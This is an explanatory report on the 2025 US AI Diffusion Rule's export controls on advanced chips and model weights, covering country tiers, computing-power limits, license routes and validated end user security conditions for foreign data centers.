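# Security requirements for foreign data centers under the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule, and what replaced them

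## How American export controls came to cover foreign data centers

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule made foreign access to advanced AI chips, and to the strongest AI models that developers keep private, depend on the country, the amount of computing power and the security of the receiving data center. Earlier American chip controls had depended mainly on whether a shipment was going to China or another country the US government considered a concern. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new rule, and it repealed most of the text in November 2026.

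### Licenses, and how they reach a chip made in Taiwan

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS the power to require one. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a BIS notice on another subject, restates that this power covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A rack of chips already in Malaysia can therefore need American permission before it changes hands there.

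BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and gives each entry an export control classification number (ECCN). Whether a shipment needs a license depends mostly on its ECCN and destination, though the recipient and intended use can also trigger the requirement. BIS publishes in advance how it will review license applications. Applicants can expect approval under a presumption of approval, unless BIS finds a problem, and denial under a presumption of denial. BIS reviews other applications case by case. A license exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a license if it meets stated conditions.

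Most advanced AI chips, whoever designed them, are made in Taiwan, so controls only on shipments from the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule applies American export rules to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Leading chip factories depend on such software and equipment, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to a data center in the Gulf can need a license from Washington without ever entering the United States. In the 2025 rule, BIS expanded this coverage for advanced chips from listed groups of countries to the whole world. This expansion is one of the few parts of the 2025 rule still in force, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An item can fall under American rules and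 still need no license, as BIS pointed out when it wrote a similar provision for AI models trained abroad.

The 2025 rule was an interim final rule, as were most of the others in this history. An American agency usually proposes a regulation, collects comments and then issues a final version. With an interim final rule, the agency puts the rule into force first, then takes comments and amends it if it sees reason to. Companies complained that BIS had consulted them too little about the 2022 chip controls. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The drawback of this method is that objections arrive when the rule is already law. BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 controls, covering 78 topics, and one commenter thought that only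 a small group of specialists could fully understand them. BIS disagreed but still simplified the calculations.

### What a data center holds, and how BIS counts it

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips that work together on very large calculations. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs become useful. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of chips and several months or more. A model's design and supporting code are often public, or at least open to imitation, but the weights are the expensive part, and the model produces nonsense without them.

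A foreign data center can therefore hold two things that matter to an export control agency, chips and model weights. A country that cannot get the chips in quantity will struggle to train a leading model. The weights are a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without having trained it and can, as BIS observed, more easily remove the safeguards that stop it from helping to make, for example, a chemical weapon. Customers can also rent the chips over a network, often from another country, without possessing them. Rules about shipments are poorly suited to this kind of use, known as remote access.

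To compare chips of different designs, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Nvidia's H100, a common data center chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The TPP of a larger installation is the sum of its chips' TPP, so a thousand H100s have a TPP of about 15.8 million. Multiplying by bit length accounts for the extra work in operations on longer numbers, so a chip doesn't rate higher just because its maker quotes its speed on shorter ones.

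TPP replaced an earlier measure, "bits × TOPS", in October 2023. Commenters had told BIS that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation", and the agency worked out the new definition with its technical advisory committee. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class, ECCN 3A090.a, and an H100 has more than three times that. TPP measures arithmetic speed but largely leaves out memory, which also limits what a cluster can train. In December 2024, BIS added separate controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI chips.

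### Three rules in two years

BIS imposed the first controls specifically on AI chips in October 2022. Exporters now needed a license to send advanced chips, computers containing them, or certain chipmaking equipment to China. They also needed one to send these items to certain companies on the Entity List, the US government's register of restricted foreign parties. BIS wanted to keep the Chinese military and intelligence services from using AI for weapons design, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance.

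Within a year, BIS had identified several ways that companies could get around these controls. Some chips not covered by the 2022 limits could train AI models almost as well as those that were. Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and they were also using and running data centers outside China that contained such chips. This was the first time the rules treated foreign data centers as a problem in their own right. For the findings about subsidiaries and data centers, BIS relied on what it called credible open-source reporting, and it named no companies and gave no sense of the scale.

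The October 2023 rule added a second test, performance density, to catch chips that had narrowly escaped the earlier controls. Performance density relates a chip's TPP to its physical size, and a chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now entered the top class if its density reached 5.92. Without this test, a buyer could have assembled many small chips into a machine as powerful as one built from restricted chips. BIS also extended the license requirement from China and Macau to three of its country groups, with exceptions for some close partners. Country Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo. The other two groups, D:1 and D:4, included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, among others. Applications for D:5 countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial, while the rest generally received a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in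 a D:5 country or Macau.

BIS applied a headquarters test to the subsidiaries. A company needed a license to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. This requirement has outlasted the 2025 rule. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the agency issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to remove doubt about it. BIS has, however, loosened its policy on direct sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to ship Nvidia's H200, and equivalent or weaker chips, to China and Macau.

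The 2023 rule left remote access almost unregulated. BIS only asked cloud companies for comments on possible further regulation, including a duty to know their customers. A separate control came three years later, when BIS (2026) described rented computing in third countries as a way of circumventing the limits on shipments. The 2023 rule also created a new difficulty, because suppliers had to apply for licenses to ship to a data center in the Gulf even if it had good security and no Chinese customers.

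BIS addressed that difficulty in October 2024 by adapting its validated end user (VEU) program, under which the US government approves a company in advance so that suppliers can ship to it without getting a license for each shipment. The program had served companies in China and India, and the Federal Register (2024) notice of 2 October opened a version of it to data centers in countries outside D:5 where advanced chips required a license. An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, describe its physical and network security, explain how it controlled its employees' access, and estimate how much computing power its various uses required. It also had to accept on-site reviews by American officials, and its own government had to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be safe.

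The operator's obligations then depended on its approval letter. BIS said it would tailor conditions to the risks of each case. An operator might, for example, have to keep out people who worked for entities of concern, or refuse such entities computing power above a set threshold. The second condition was an early attempt to deal with remote access through a commitment from the data center operator. The tailoring suited BIS, but a company planning a data center could not look up the standard it would have to meet. The program was also irrelevant to much of the world. Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil were outside the three country groups, and a buyer there could generally import advanced chips in any quantity without a license, unless it had a parent in a D:5 country or Macau or planned a prohibited use. Neither this program nor the rules before it covered model weights.

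### The case BIS made in January 2025

BIS described the 2025 rule as a logical extension of its earlier controls. Those controls rested on the view that even a small number of chips could help an adversary's military. The new rule addressed large numbers of chips in places that were not themselves suspect, because large clusters could train the most advanced models. BIS cited assessments by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that AI could support military and cyber operations and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

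BIS's first reason for acting worldwide was diversion. It wrote that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and that some risk remained even with a trusted customer in an allied state. The 2023 headquarters test already required those subsidiaries to get a license, which weakens the argument a little. But a worldwide requirement let BIS see the transaction beforehand. BIS made this point too, saying it wanted to know where advanced chips were, who held them and what they were doing with them.

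BIS argued that a thief can copy model weights and send them anywhere at once, and that nobody can reliably recover the copies. A stolen shipment of chips, by contrast, is a finite loss. BIS gave the hypothetical example of a terrorist organization that obtains an advanced model and permanently keeps its full capabilities. This reasoning does not depend on a record of past thefts, but it does not help estimate how likely a theft is.

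The third reason, American technological leadership, was partly a reason to allow exports. BIS accepted that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad, and to store their models there to serve foreign customers well. It also accepted that the world would not get the full benefit of AI unless reliable foreign companies could obtain large numbers of chips. A ban would have defeated these aims, so the agency chose what it called staged diffusion, in which the largest clusters and newest model weights would spread only after there had been time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards.

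The AI Diffusion Rule set controls on chips, model weights and data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license to export chips to any destination, but eased this requirement with exceptions for 18 partner countries and for small orders, and with quantity limits for most other countries. It also created a new classification, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Data center operators seeking validated end user (VEU) status would have to meet 19 security conditions listed in the regulation itself, whereas the 2024 program had left such conditions to individual letters.

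BIS chose not to control open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to download. It judged that the best open models were then weaker than the best closed ones and that open models' value to researchers and small companies outweighed the danger "for now". BIS also chose not to add restrictions on ordinary use of a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running elsewhere and receive answers. A hospital in Brazil, for example, could keep querying the most capable American model while the model's weights stayed in Virginia. The rule governed where chips and weights were kept, so misuse by a paying API customer was a matter for the model's developer or other laws.

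### The rule's dates

- 15 January 2025: BIS published the rule in the Federal Register, with legal effect from 13 January. Companies had 120 days before they needed to comply with most of it, although BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained that they could use some of the new exceptions and authorizations at once.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, tell its enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.
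- 15 May 2025: Compliance with most of the rule fell due, two days after that announcement. The public comment period closed the same day.
- 15 January 2026: Compliance fell due for paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the security conditions, the three that also applied to companies receiving closed weights under a license exception. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and it was still there months later when the law firm Miller & Chevalier wrote its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).
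- 19 November 2026: BIS repealed most of the rule through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), another interim final rule, in which it stated that it had never enforced the old one.

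## Working out a country's tier and its limit on computing power

Under the 2025 rule, an exporter of AI chips had to determine the buyer's tier and then choose a form of authorization open to that buyer. Some orders needed neither step, because the worldwide license requirement covered only the top class of chips, ECCN 3A090.a, and computers containing them. Nvidia's H20 fell below that class, so it did not count against any country's limit, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) noted. BIS also widened an older license exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, which let companies ship chips as powerful as the top class without a license anywhere outside tier 3, if the maker had not designed or marketed them for data centers.

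The widened exception partly addresses an objection from the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chip industry's trade body, that the rule controlled consumer products such as gaming hardware. Exporters could still ship a powerful gaming card without a license, but they had to work out that the exception applied, and the association wanted BIS to simplify it.

### Finding the tier

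BIS required a tier 1 country to have a government that had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology. The country also needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. BIS put 18 partners in tier 1. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

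Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in that group, along with less obvious members such as Cambodia, Lebanon and Nicaragua. Every country outside tiers 1 and 3 was in tier 2.

BIS published no country-by-country findings, so outsiders could only guess why a country was not in tier 1. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) suggests that the US government wanted partners whose export rules and enforcement closely matched its own, and that some loyal allies fell short or looked like diversion risks. This would explain why Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal were left out, but it is an inference from the list. Tier 2 put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland under the same default limits as Yemen.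 The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that tier 2 contained more than twenty NATO allies (the correct number is 19) and asked BIS to use its existing groups of low-risk countries instead.

BIS considered where the chips were going, where the buyer had its headquarters, and where the buyer's ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) had its headquarters. The parent's location mattered because a company can set up a subsidiary in Tokyo within weeks, and BIS had already found Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. A buyer could use the tier 1 exception only if all three locations were in tier 1 countries. If any of them was in a tier 3 country, the license application faced a presumption of denial.

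According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the parent test for tier 3 companies dated from 17 November 2023. It was originally in a section of the regulations about end users. The 2025 rule moved the test for the top class of chips out of that section, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

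Companies with ties to both tier 1 and tier 2 countries were harder to place. BIS set a presumption of approval for shipments to a tier 1 country or a company headquartered in one, and a country-by-country limit for shipments to a tier 2 country or a company headquartered in one. An American cloud company building in Malaysia fit both descriptions. BIS partly resolved this in the questions and answers it published with the rule. Any computing power licensed to a company without validated end user (VEU) status would count against the host country's limit, so an American company without that status would have drawn on Malaysia's allocation like any local buyer. BIS also left "headquartered" undefined, and the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for a definition and a way to confirm a company's controlling headquarters.

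### Choosing a route

Five main routes were open to buyers outside tier 3.

| Route | Who could use it | Quantity limit | Counted against the host country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) | Tier 1 companies, for sites in tier 1 | None | No |
| Low Processing Performance (LPP) | Any owner with no tier 3 headquarters or parent | 26.9 million TPP per owner per calendar year | No |
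| Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) | Private companies that develop, make or store the chips | None | No |
| Ordinary license, tier 2 | Buyers without VEU status | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | Yes |
| VEU status | Approved data center operators | Separate limits for each operator | No |

The AIA exception was the easiest one for a large buyer to use. The owner of the chips signed one certificate, and the exporter then told the owner in writing which shipments fell under the exception. According to the BIS text, the owner promised not to send the chips to prohibited users or for prohibited uses, and not to pass them without permission to a company based or headquartered outside tier 1. The owner also promised not to rent such a company enough computing power to train a model in the controlled class, ECCN 4E091. The exporter had to file the certificate with BIS only if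 the owner was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, told readers that "no restrictions apply" to chip sales to the 18 partners. That was true of quantity, but the promise about renting did restrict use. A French cloud company could rent its chips to a Brazilian firm for everyday work, but it needed BIS's permission before letting that firm train a model with 10^26 operations on them. (AIA also covered some transfers of model weights, on separate conditions.)

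LPP let universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses buy small quantities of chips without applying for a license. BIS set the limit well below the quantity needed to train the most advanced models. The limit covered all purchases by companies with the same ultimate parent, from all suppliers combined, so a group could not increase its allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries or exporters. However, an owner headquartered in tier 1 could count a shipment against the allowance of another company that would operate the chips. Sales through distributors and transfers within a country did not qualify.

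LPP required little paperwork. The buyer certified that it had not reached its annual limit, and had to report when it did. The exporter sent BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping, and had to notify BIS before a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The White House wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders would fit within LPP, but gave no figures.

BIS created the ACM license exception to keep the rule from disrupting supply chains. A private server factory in Mexico, for example, could receive any number of chips, install them in computers and ship the computers to customers outside tier 3, but it could not use the chips to train a model. Suppliers had to keep records of what entered and left each factory and update them at least every six months. The exception excluded companies under government control. It also did not cover repair and refurbishment,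 because export regulations class them as "use" and not "production". The Semiconductor Industry Association expected this gap to lead to unnecessary license applications.

A tier 2 buyer without VEU status needed an ordinary license to get more than LPP allowed. The applicant filed separately for each country, stated the total TPP and attached a purchase order or equivalent contract. BIS would generally license only the quantity on that order, for one year. It reviewed applications under a presumption of approval until the country reached its allocation of 790 million TPP. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the allocation.

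Once a country's allocation was used up, BIS would review further license applications under a policy of denial. Buyers could still use the LPP license exception or seek VEU status, which had a separate, much larger allowance. BIS planned to review allocations every year with the State, Defense and Energy Departments, but it set no allocations for years after 2027.

BIS could also raise the allocation by up to 100 percent, to 1.58 billion TPP, if the host government negotiated an agreement giving the United States suitable assurances about protecting the chips. A company could start this process by using its license application to request an increase and name the officials in its government whom BIS should contact. The White House described these agreements more broadly, as aligning a country with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

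BIS created a list for countries that had given such assurances, but the list was empty when BIS published the rule. It was still empty in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), when checked on 28 July 2025. By then BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule, so governments had little reason to negotiate for a place on the list.

### What a fixed limit buys

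The number of chips a limit allows is the limit divided by the TPP of one chip. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a country allocation of 790 million allows about 49,900 H100s. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so the same limit allows fewer of them. Harithas calculates that a country could import 21,987 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,192 of its later GB300s, which implies a TPP of roughly 59,900 for each GB300.

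| Limit | TPP | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPP, per owner per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| Country allocation with full assurances | 1,580 million | 99,800 | 26,400 |

Harithas describes this as a shrinking cap and says the performance of AI hardware has been doubling every 1.9 years. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that the TPP of some member companies' products had nearly quadrupled over two years, and called the LPP limit already outdated.

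The limit shrinks only in the number of chips, because 13,200 GB300s do as much arithmetic as 49,900 H100s. A hospital running the same software would lose nothing when its supplier moved to the newer chip, but a developer in a tier 2 country trying to keep up with American laboratories would fall behind, because those laboratories could keep adding chips while its country's total computing power stayed fixed. BIS wanted something close to this result, writing that the allocation would let buyers in tier 2 develop any model "short of the frontier".

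Chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million, one year's LPP allowance, would need roughly 344 days to complete a frontier training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold for controlled model weights. That assumes they run at their full rated 8-bit speed, about 3.4 × 10^18 operations per second. Actual training runs operate well below rated speed, so they would take considerably longer. This supports BIS's view that a single LPP allowance was small. But the allowance renewed every January, and a buyer who used all of it in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would own about 5,100 H100s, enough to cut the theoretical time to 115 days.

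A single cluster using a country's whole allocation would reach the same threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full rated speed. Even if the real run took several times as long, a company holding most of the allocation could have trained a model in the controlled class. The allocation would therefore keep tier 2 developers behind the frontier only if several buyers divided it or the best American models soon needed far more than 10^26 operations.

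### A tier 2 company orders 10,000 H100s

Suppose a cloud company headquartered in Malaysia, with no foreign parent, wants 10,000 H100s for a data center near Kuala Lumpur. The order comes to 10,000 × 15,832, or about 158 million TPP. The company cannot use AIA because Malaysia is in tier 2. It also cannot use ACM because it intends to run the chips and rent them out.

The company could receive 1,699 chips a year under LPP, so it would get the last of the 10,000 in the sixth year. It could reasonably take 1,699 chips under LPP immediately and apply for a license for the other 8,301. The supplier would have to sell the LPP chips directly to the company, since a purchase through a local distributor would not qualify.

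The license application would include a purchase order and list a total of about 131 million TPP, or 17 percent of Malaysia's allocation. If the company skipped LPP and licensed the whole order, it would use 20 percent of the allocation. BIS would presume approval if enough of the allocation remained. If other buyers already held licenses for 700 million TPP, the remaining 90 million would cover about 5,700 H100s. The rule did not specify whether BIS would approve part of an order that crossed the limit.

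The company's other options would then depend on government decisions. Malaysia could offer assurances and obtain up to another 790 million TPP, or the company could apply for VEU status. Switching chips would help only if the company needed less total computing power. About 2,640 GB300s would match the computing power of the original order and use the same share of the allocation, while 10,000 would use 76 percent.

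If the company's ultimate parent were headquartered in Shanghai, BIS would presume denial regardless of how much of Malaysia's allocation was left, and the company also couldn't use the LPP license exception.

### Where the count could go wrong

BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody saw how these limits would work in practice. The weaknesses described below are based on the rule's text and on predictions by companies that commented on it.

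A buyer could try to exceed its LPP allowance by splitting an order among suppliers. This would break the rule, but each supplier saw only its own sales and had to rely on the buyer's certificate. BIS could add up the certificates, though for shipments below the 3.2 million TPP notification level it might not receive them until a month after the chips had left. Also, the model certificate in the regulation only had the buyer state that it had not yet reached the limit, although BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that the buyer must certify that the new order would not take it over the limit. A buyer with 26 million TPP could truthfully sign the model certificate and order another 26 million, but the shipment would still be illegal.

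Shell companies posed a harder problem, because the per-company limit applied to each ultimate parent. Ten shells with no visible links could each receive 1,699 H100s a year, none of which would count toward the country's limit. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from an AI developer that strongly supported the rule, valued one such order at about $40 million and warned that it could proceed without review. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold but did not propose a number. It suggested that the government's End-User Review Committee choose one after weighing smuggling against legitimate trade.

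Anthropic's evidence shows that smugglers use intermediaries, but it is weaker on whether they would have used LPP. In one case Anthropic cites, Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers containing Nvidia chips to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. That sum would equal about ten maximum LPP orders, so smugglers could plausibly have used LPP at that scale. In another case, 53,000 chips worth $12 million were sent to China through a South Korean company. They averaged about $226 each, far less than a data center chip, so the case has little bearing on the LPP threshold.

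The ban on distributors was one defense against shell companies, because it required the exporter to deal directly with the owner. The Semiconductor Industry Association considered the ban unnecessary, arguing that the manufacturer of a data center system usually has to know the customer's network, power supply and intended use to provide the right equipment, even if a distributor handles the sale. This argument is persuasive for a large custom installation but weaker for an order of a few hundred chips, which a reseller could more easily supply from stock.

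BIS approved applications until a country's allocation was used up, so a company that waited might get nothing. The association predicted that companies would apply early and ask for more than they needed, partly to shut out competitors, and that one large cloud company could take a country's whole allocation. It also objected that India and Luxembourg had the same allocation despite their very different populations.

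BIS had tried to prevent hoarding by requiring a purchase order and limiting most licenses to a year. But it allowed purchase orders that were conditional on license approval, which made it easy to claim computing power early. It also counted computing power against the country's limit when it granted a license, so chips that never shipped could use up part of the limit that another buyer wanted.

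The association also warned that BIS could count the same chips more than once during manufacturing. A separate rule published a day after the 2025 rule presumed that many advanced wafers and unfinished chips were data center products. In its hypothetical example, chips totaling 0.9 million TPP passed through factories in several countries and added 2.7 million TPP to those countries' combined counts. BIS had excluded ACM shipments from the country totals, which should have prevented much of this repeated counting. The problem would remain for factories that could not use ACM, such as those under government control.

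BIS was inconsistent about how to count computing power against a country's limit. Its introduction to the rule described adding up the computing power licensed to a country "in a given calendar year", which would have allowed a country to receive 790 million TPP three times by the end of 2027. The regulation itself added it up cumulatively from 2025. The cumulative reading is the better one because the regulation is the binding text, and because BIS also called the figure a total for the whole period elsewhere in the introduction.

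BIS also described the allocation as a limit on installed chips, and said chips would stop counting once they failed, left the country or were resold. But it planned to track the total through purchase orders, which would not record any of those events.

BIS promised to publish each country's running total on its website. The 15 January 2025 version of the page started the count on 1 January, and by 10 February BIS had changed this to 13 January, the date the rule took effect. BIS would have had to keep the total current, because exporters needed to know how much of the limit remained before they applied. The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that BIS had the staff to administer and enforce the rule while the federal government was cutting jobs. Anthropic, which disagreed with the association about almost everything else in the rule, asked for more enforcement money for BIS.

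## Qualifying as a validated end user

A company could apply to become a validated end user (VEU) if it wanted more chips in a tier 2 country than the LPP exception or the country's allocation allowed. In the 2025 rule, BIS split the October 2024 data center VEU program in two. A universal VEU needed one approval to build in any country outside tier 3, while a national VEU needed a separate approval for each country. Both had to accept the 19 conditions in Supplement No. 10. Some dealt with buildings and computer security and mostly referred to published standards. The rest concerned the company's owners, suppliers, customers and host government, and applicants had much less guidance on how to meet them.

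### Who applied

Universal status was open only to companies that had their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in tier 1. Tier 2 companies could seek national status, and so could tier 1 companies that preferred it. The Malaysian cloud company that wanted 10,000 H100s near Kuala Lumpur could therefore apply only for national status, and would have needed a second approval to build in Thailand.

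Under BIS's loosely worded eligibility test for national status, a company could qualify by being "located in" an eligible country, so on a literal reading the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company could apply. The subsidiary would then have failed the ownership test in paragraph 13 of the conditions.

Several companies often share the work of a data center. One may own and guard the building, while another owns the chips and a third runs the network. BIS made the owner of the chips responsible for the application. It did not explain this choice, but the limits on computing power also counted chips by owner. If the owner could not vouch for the whole site, it had to name the other companies and obtain signed certifications or written assurances from them.

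If a separate company operated the chips, it also needed VEU status. The regulation required an operator working for a universal VEU to hold universal status itself, which only tier 1 companies could get. So an American company could not have used its universal status at a site where a Malaysian firm ran its chips. In its introduction to the rule, BIS asked only that both companies have "a VEU authorization", but the regulation is the binding text.

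The application resembled the one BIS had designed in October 2024, with a few changes. Only applicants for national status still had to list their current and potential customers. They also had to explain how they could verify that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring ping times, the delay before a machine answers a signal from a nearby secure server. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within two milliseconds, the machine that replied is at most 200 kilometers away, so it cannot be in Singapore. An operator can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. However, the method locates only the machine that answers, and BIS did not say how an operator should link that machine to particular chips.

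### The interagency review

The End-User Review Committee decided each application. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* lists the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce as its members, with Commerce as chair and other agencies joining as needed. The members had to agree unanimously to grant a company VEU status, but a majority could revoke it. An agency that disagreed with a decision could appeal to a higher interagency body, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy.

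The committee had 30 days to decide after all its agencies received a complete application. This period was paused whenever the committee was waiting for more information from the applicant, so a complicated case could take much longer. A company that was refused could still apply for ordinary licenses.

BIS could not add conditions beyond Supplement No. 10 when it first approved a universal VEU, but it could impose extra requirements on a national VEU, depending on the risks it saw in the country. Tier 1 companies therefore got most of the predictability that the October 2024 program had lacked, and tier 2 companies less of it.

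Even a universal VEU had to notify BIS 180 days before chips could go to a new data center. Under paragraph 5, it also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a country it had not previously mentioned. BIS could require a license for the move or set more conditions for entering the country. A company planning a site in Indonesia would have known the general conditions in advance, but not whether BIS would change them.

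### How many chips a national VEU could own

BIS limited the total computing power each national VEU could install in a country. The limit rose each quarter until 2027.

| Period | Limit in millions of TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| April to June 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| July to September 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| October to December 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
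| January to March 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| April to June 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| July to September 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| October to December 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Every limit is a multiple of 15,825, which is very close to the TPP of an H100, so BIS evidently started from round numbers of chips.

Each approved company had its own limit, separate from the country's allocation, so five national VEUs in Malaysia could together have owned 1.6 million H100s in 2027. Malaysian buyers using ordinary licenses would have shared fewer than 50,000. The Malaysian company's order for 10,000 H100s would have fit within its limit from the first quarter. A company could also hold national status in several countries, with a full limit in each.

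BIS wrote that the limits represented clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. It did not publish the analysis, but moving the limits in the table back a year gives a rough version of its forecast. The limit of 120,000 H100s for early 2026 suggests that BIS expected a frontier cluster to have about that many in early 2025, and the limit of 320,000 for early 2027 suggests that it expected about 320,000 in early 2026. These figures imply that BIS expected frontier clusters to grow about 2.7 times a year.

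The limit was the same for all four quarters of 2027. If clusters kept growing as BIS expected, the 12-month lag for a national VEU at its limit would have grown to almost two years by that December. BIS may have intended to revise the figures in its annual reviews.

A limit on a company's chips in a country is also a poor measure of its largest cluster. A cloud company might spread its 320,000 H100s over several sites and use most of them to serve customers, leaving far fewer for training, while another company might connect them all for a single training run. Even the first limit, 633 million TPP, was enough for 10^26 operations in about 15 days at full rated speed. The limits alone would not have kept national VEUs from training models in the controlled class, so BIS relied on paragraph 7, which required them to get permission first.

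### What a universal VEU could build abroad

Universal VEUs had no fixed limit, but paragraph 6 restricted the share of their computing power that they could place in various parts of the world. BIS calculated the share from all the top-class chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

An American company with computing power equal to one million H100s would have had to keep at least half, or 500,000 H100s, in the United States. It could have placed up to 25 percent, or 250,000, outside tier 1, but no more than 7 percent, or 70,000, in any one tier 2 country. To use the full 250,000, it would have needed sites in at least four tier 2 countries. A French company of the same size would have faced the same 25 and 7 percent limits but would not have had to keep any particular share in France.

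The shares let a company expand in tier 2 only as fast as it expanded elsewhere. For every H100 it placed in Malaysia, it needed more than 13 in other countries. BIS had argued that American companies might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead in AI, and the 50 percent requirement kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. BIS gave no calculation for any of these percentages.

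National status could have allowed more chips for a company that wanted one very large site in a tier 2 country. The American company in the example could place 70,000 H100s in Malaysia as a universal VEU, but the national limit passed that number in the third quarter of 2025 and reached 320,000 in 2027. The company would have needed about 4.6 million H100s in total before universal status allowed it 320,000 in Malaysia. Holding both kinds of approval would not have helped, because everything a universal VEU owned counted under paragraph 6. National status also had drawbacks, including the extra requirements BIS could impose and the need for an agreement with the host government. BIS wrote that companies could apply for it "with certain limitations", but did not explain them.

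Universal status could even reduce an American company's freedom in tier 1. Under the AIA exception, the company could send any number of chips to its own data centers in Japan or Norway. Once it became a universal VEU, those chips counted toward a limit of half its computing power outside the United States. This would have mattered little to a company with most of its data centers at home, but a smaller American cloud company that had built mainly in Europe might have already been over the limit when it applied.

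### Military ties, Chinese equipment and investors

Under paragraph 2, an applicant was not allowed to have ties to military or military-intelligence end users. Such ties included research agreements and joint activities. The ban also covered the applicant's parents and subsidiaries, and their staff when acting in their professional roles. BIS wanted to keep chips away from companies that might help a rival's military, directly or through shared research.

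An applicant could search its contracts for such ties, but it would have struggled to prove that none existed among thousands of employees in several countries. A researcher, for example, might have worked with a university laboratory without knowing that the laboratory also served the Chinese military. Paragraph 2 also did not name the countries it covered, so it was unclear whether a cloud company's work hosting data for its own country's army counted. It probably did not, because BIS titled the paragraph "Foreign Military and Intelligence Ties" and, in the revised application form, asked only about government and military organizations in tier 3 countries.

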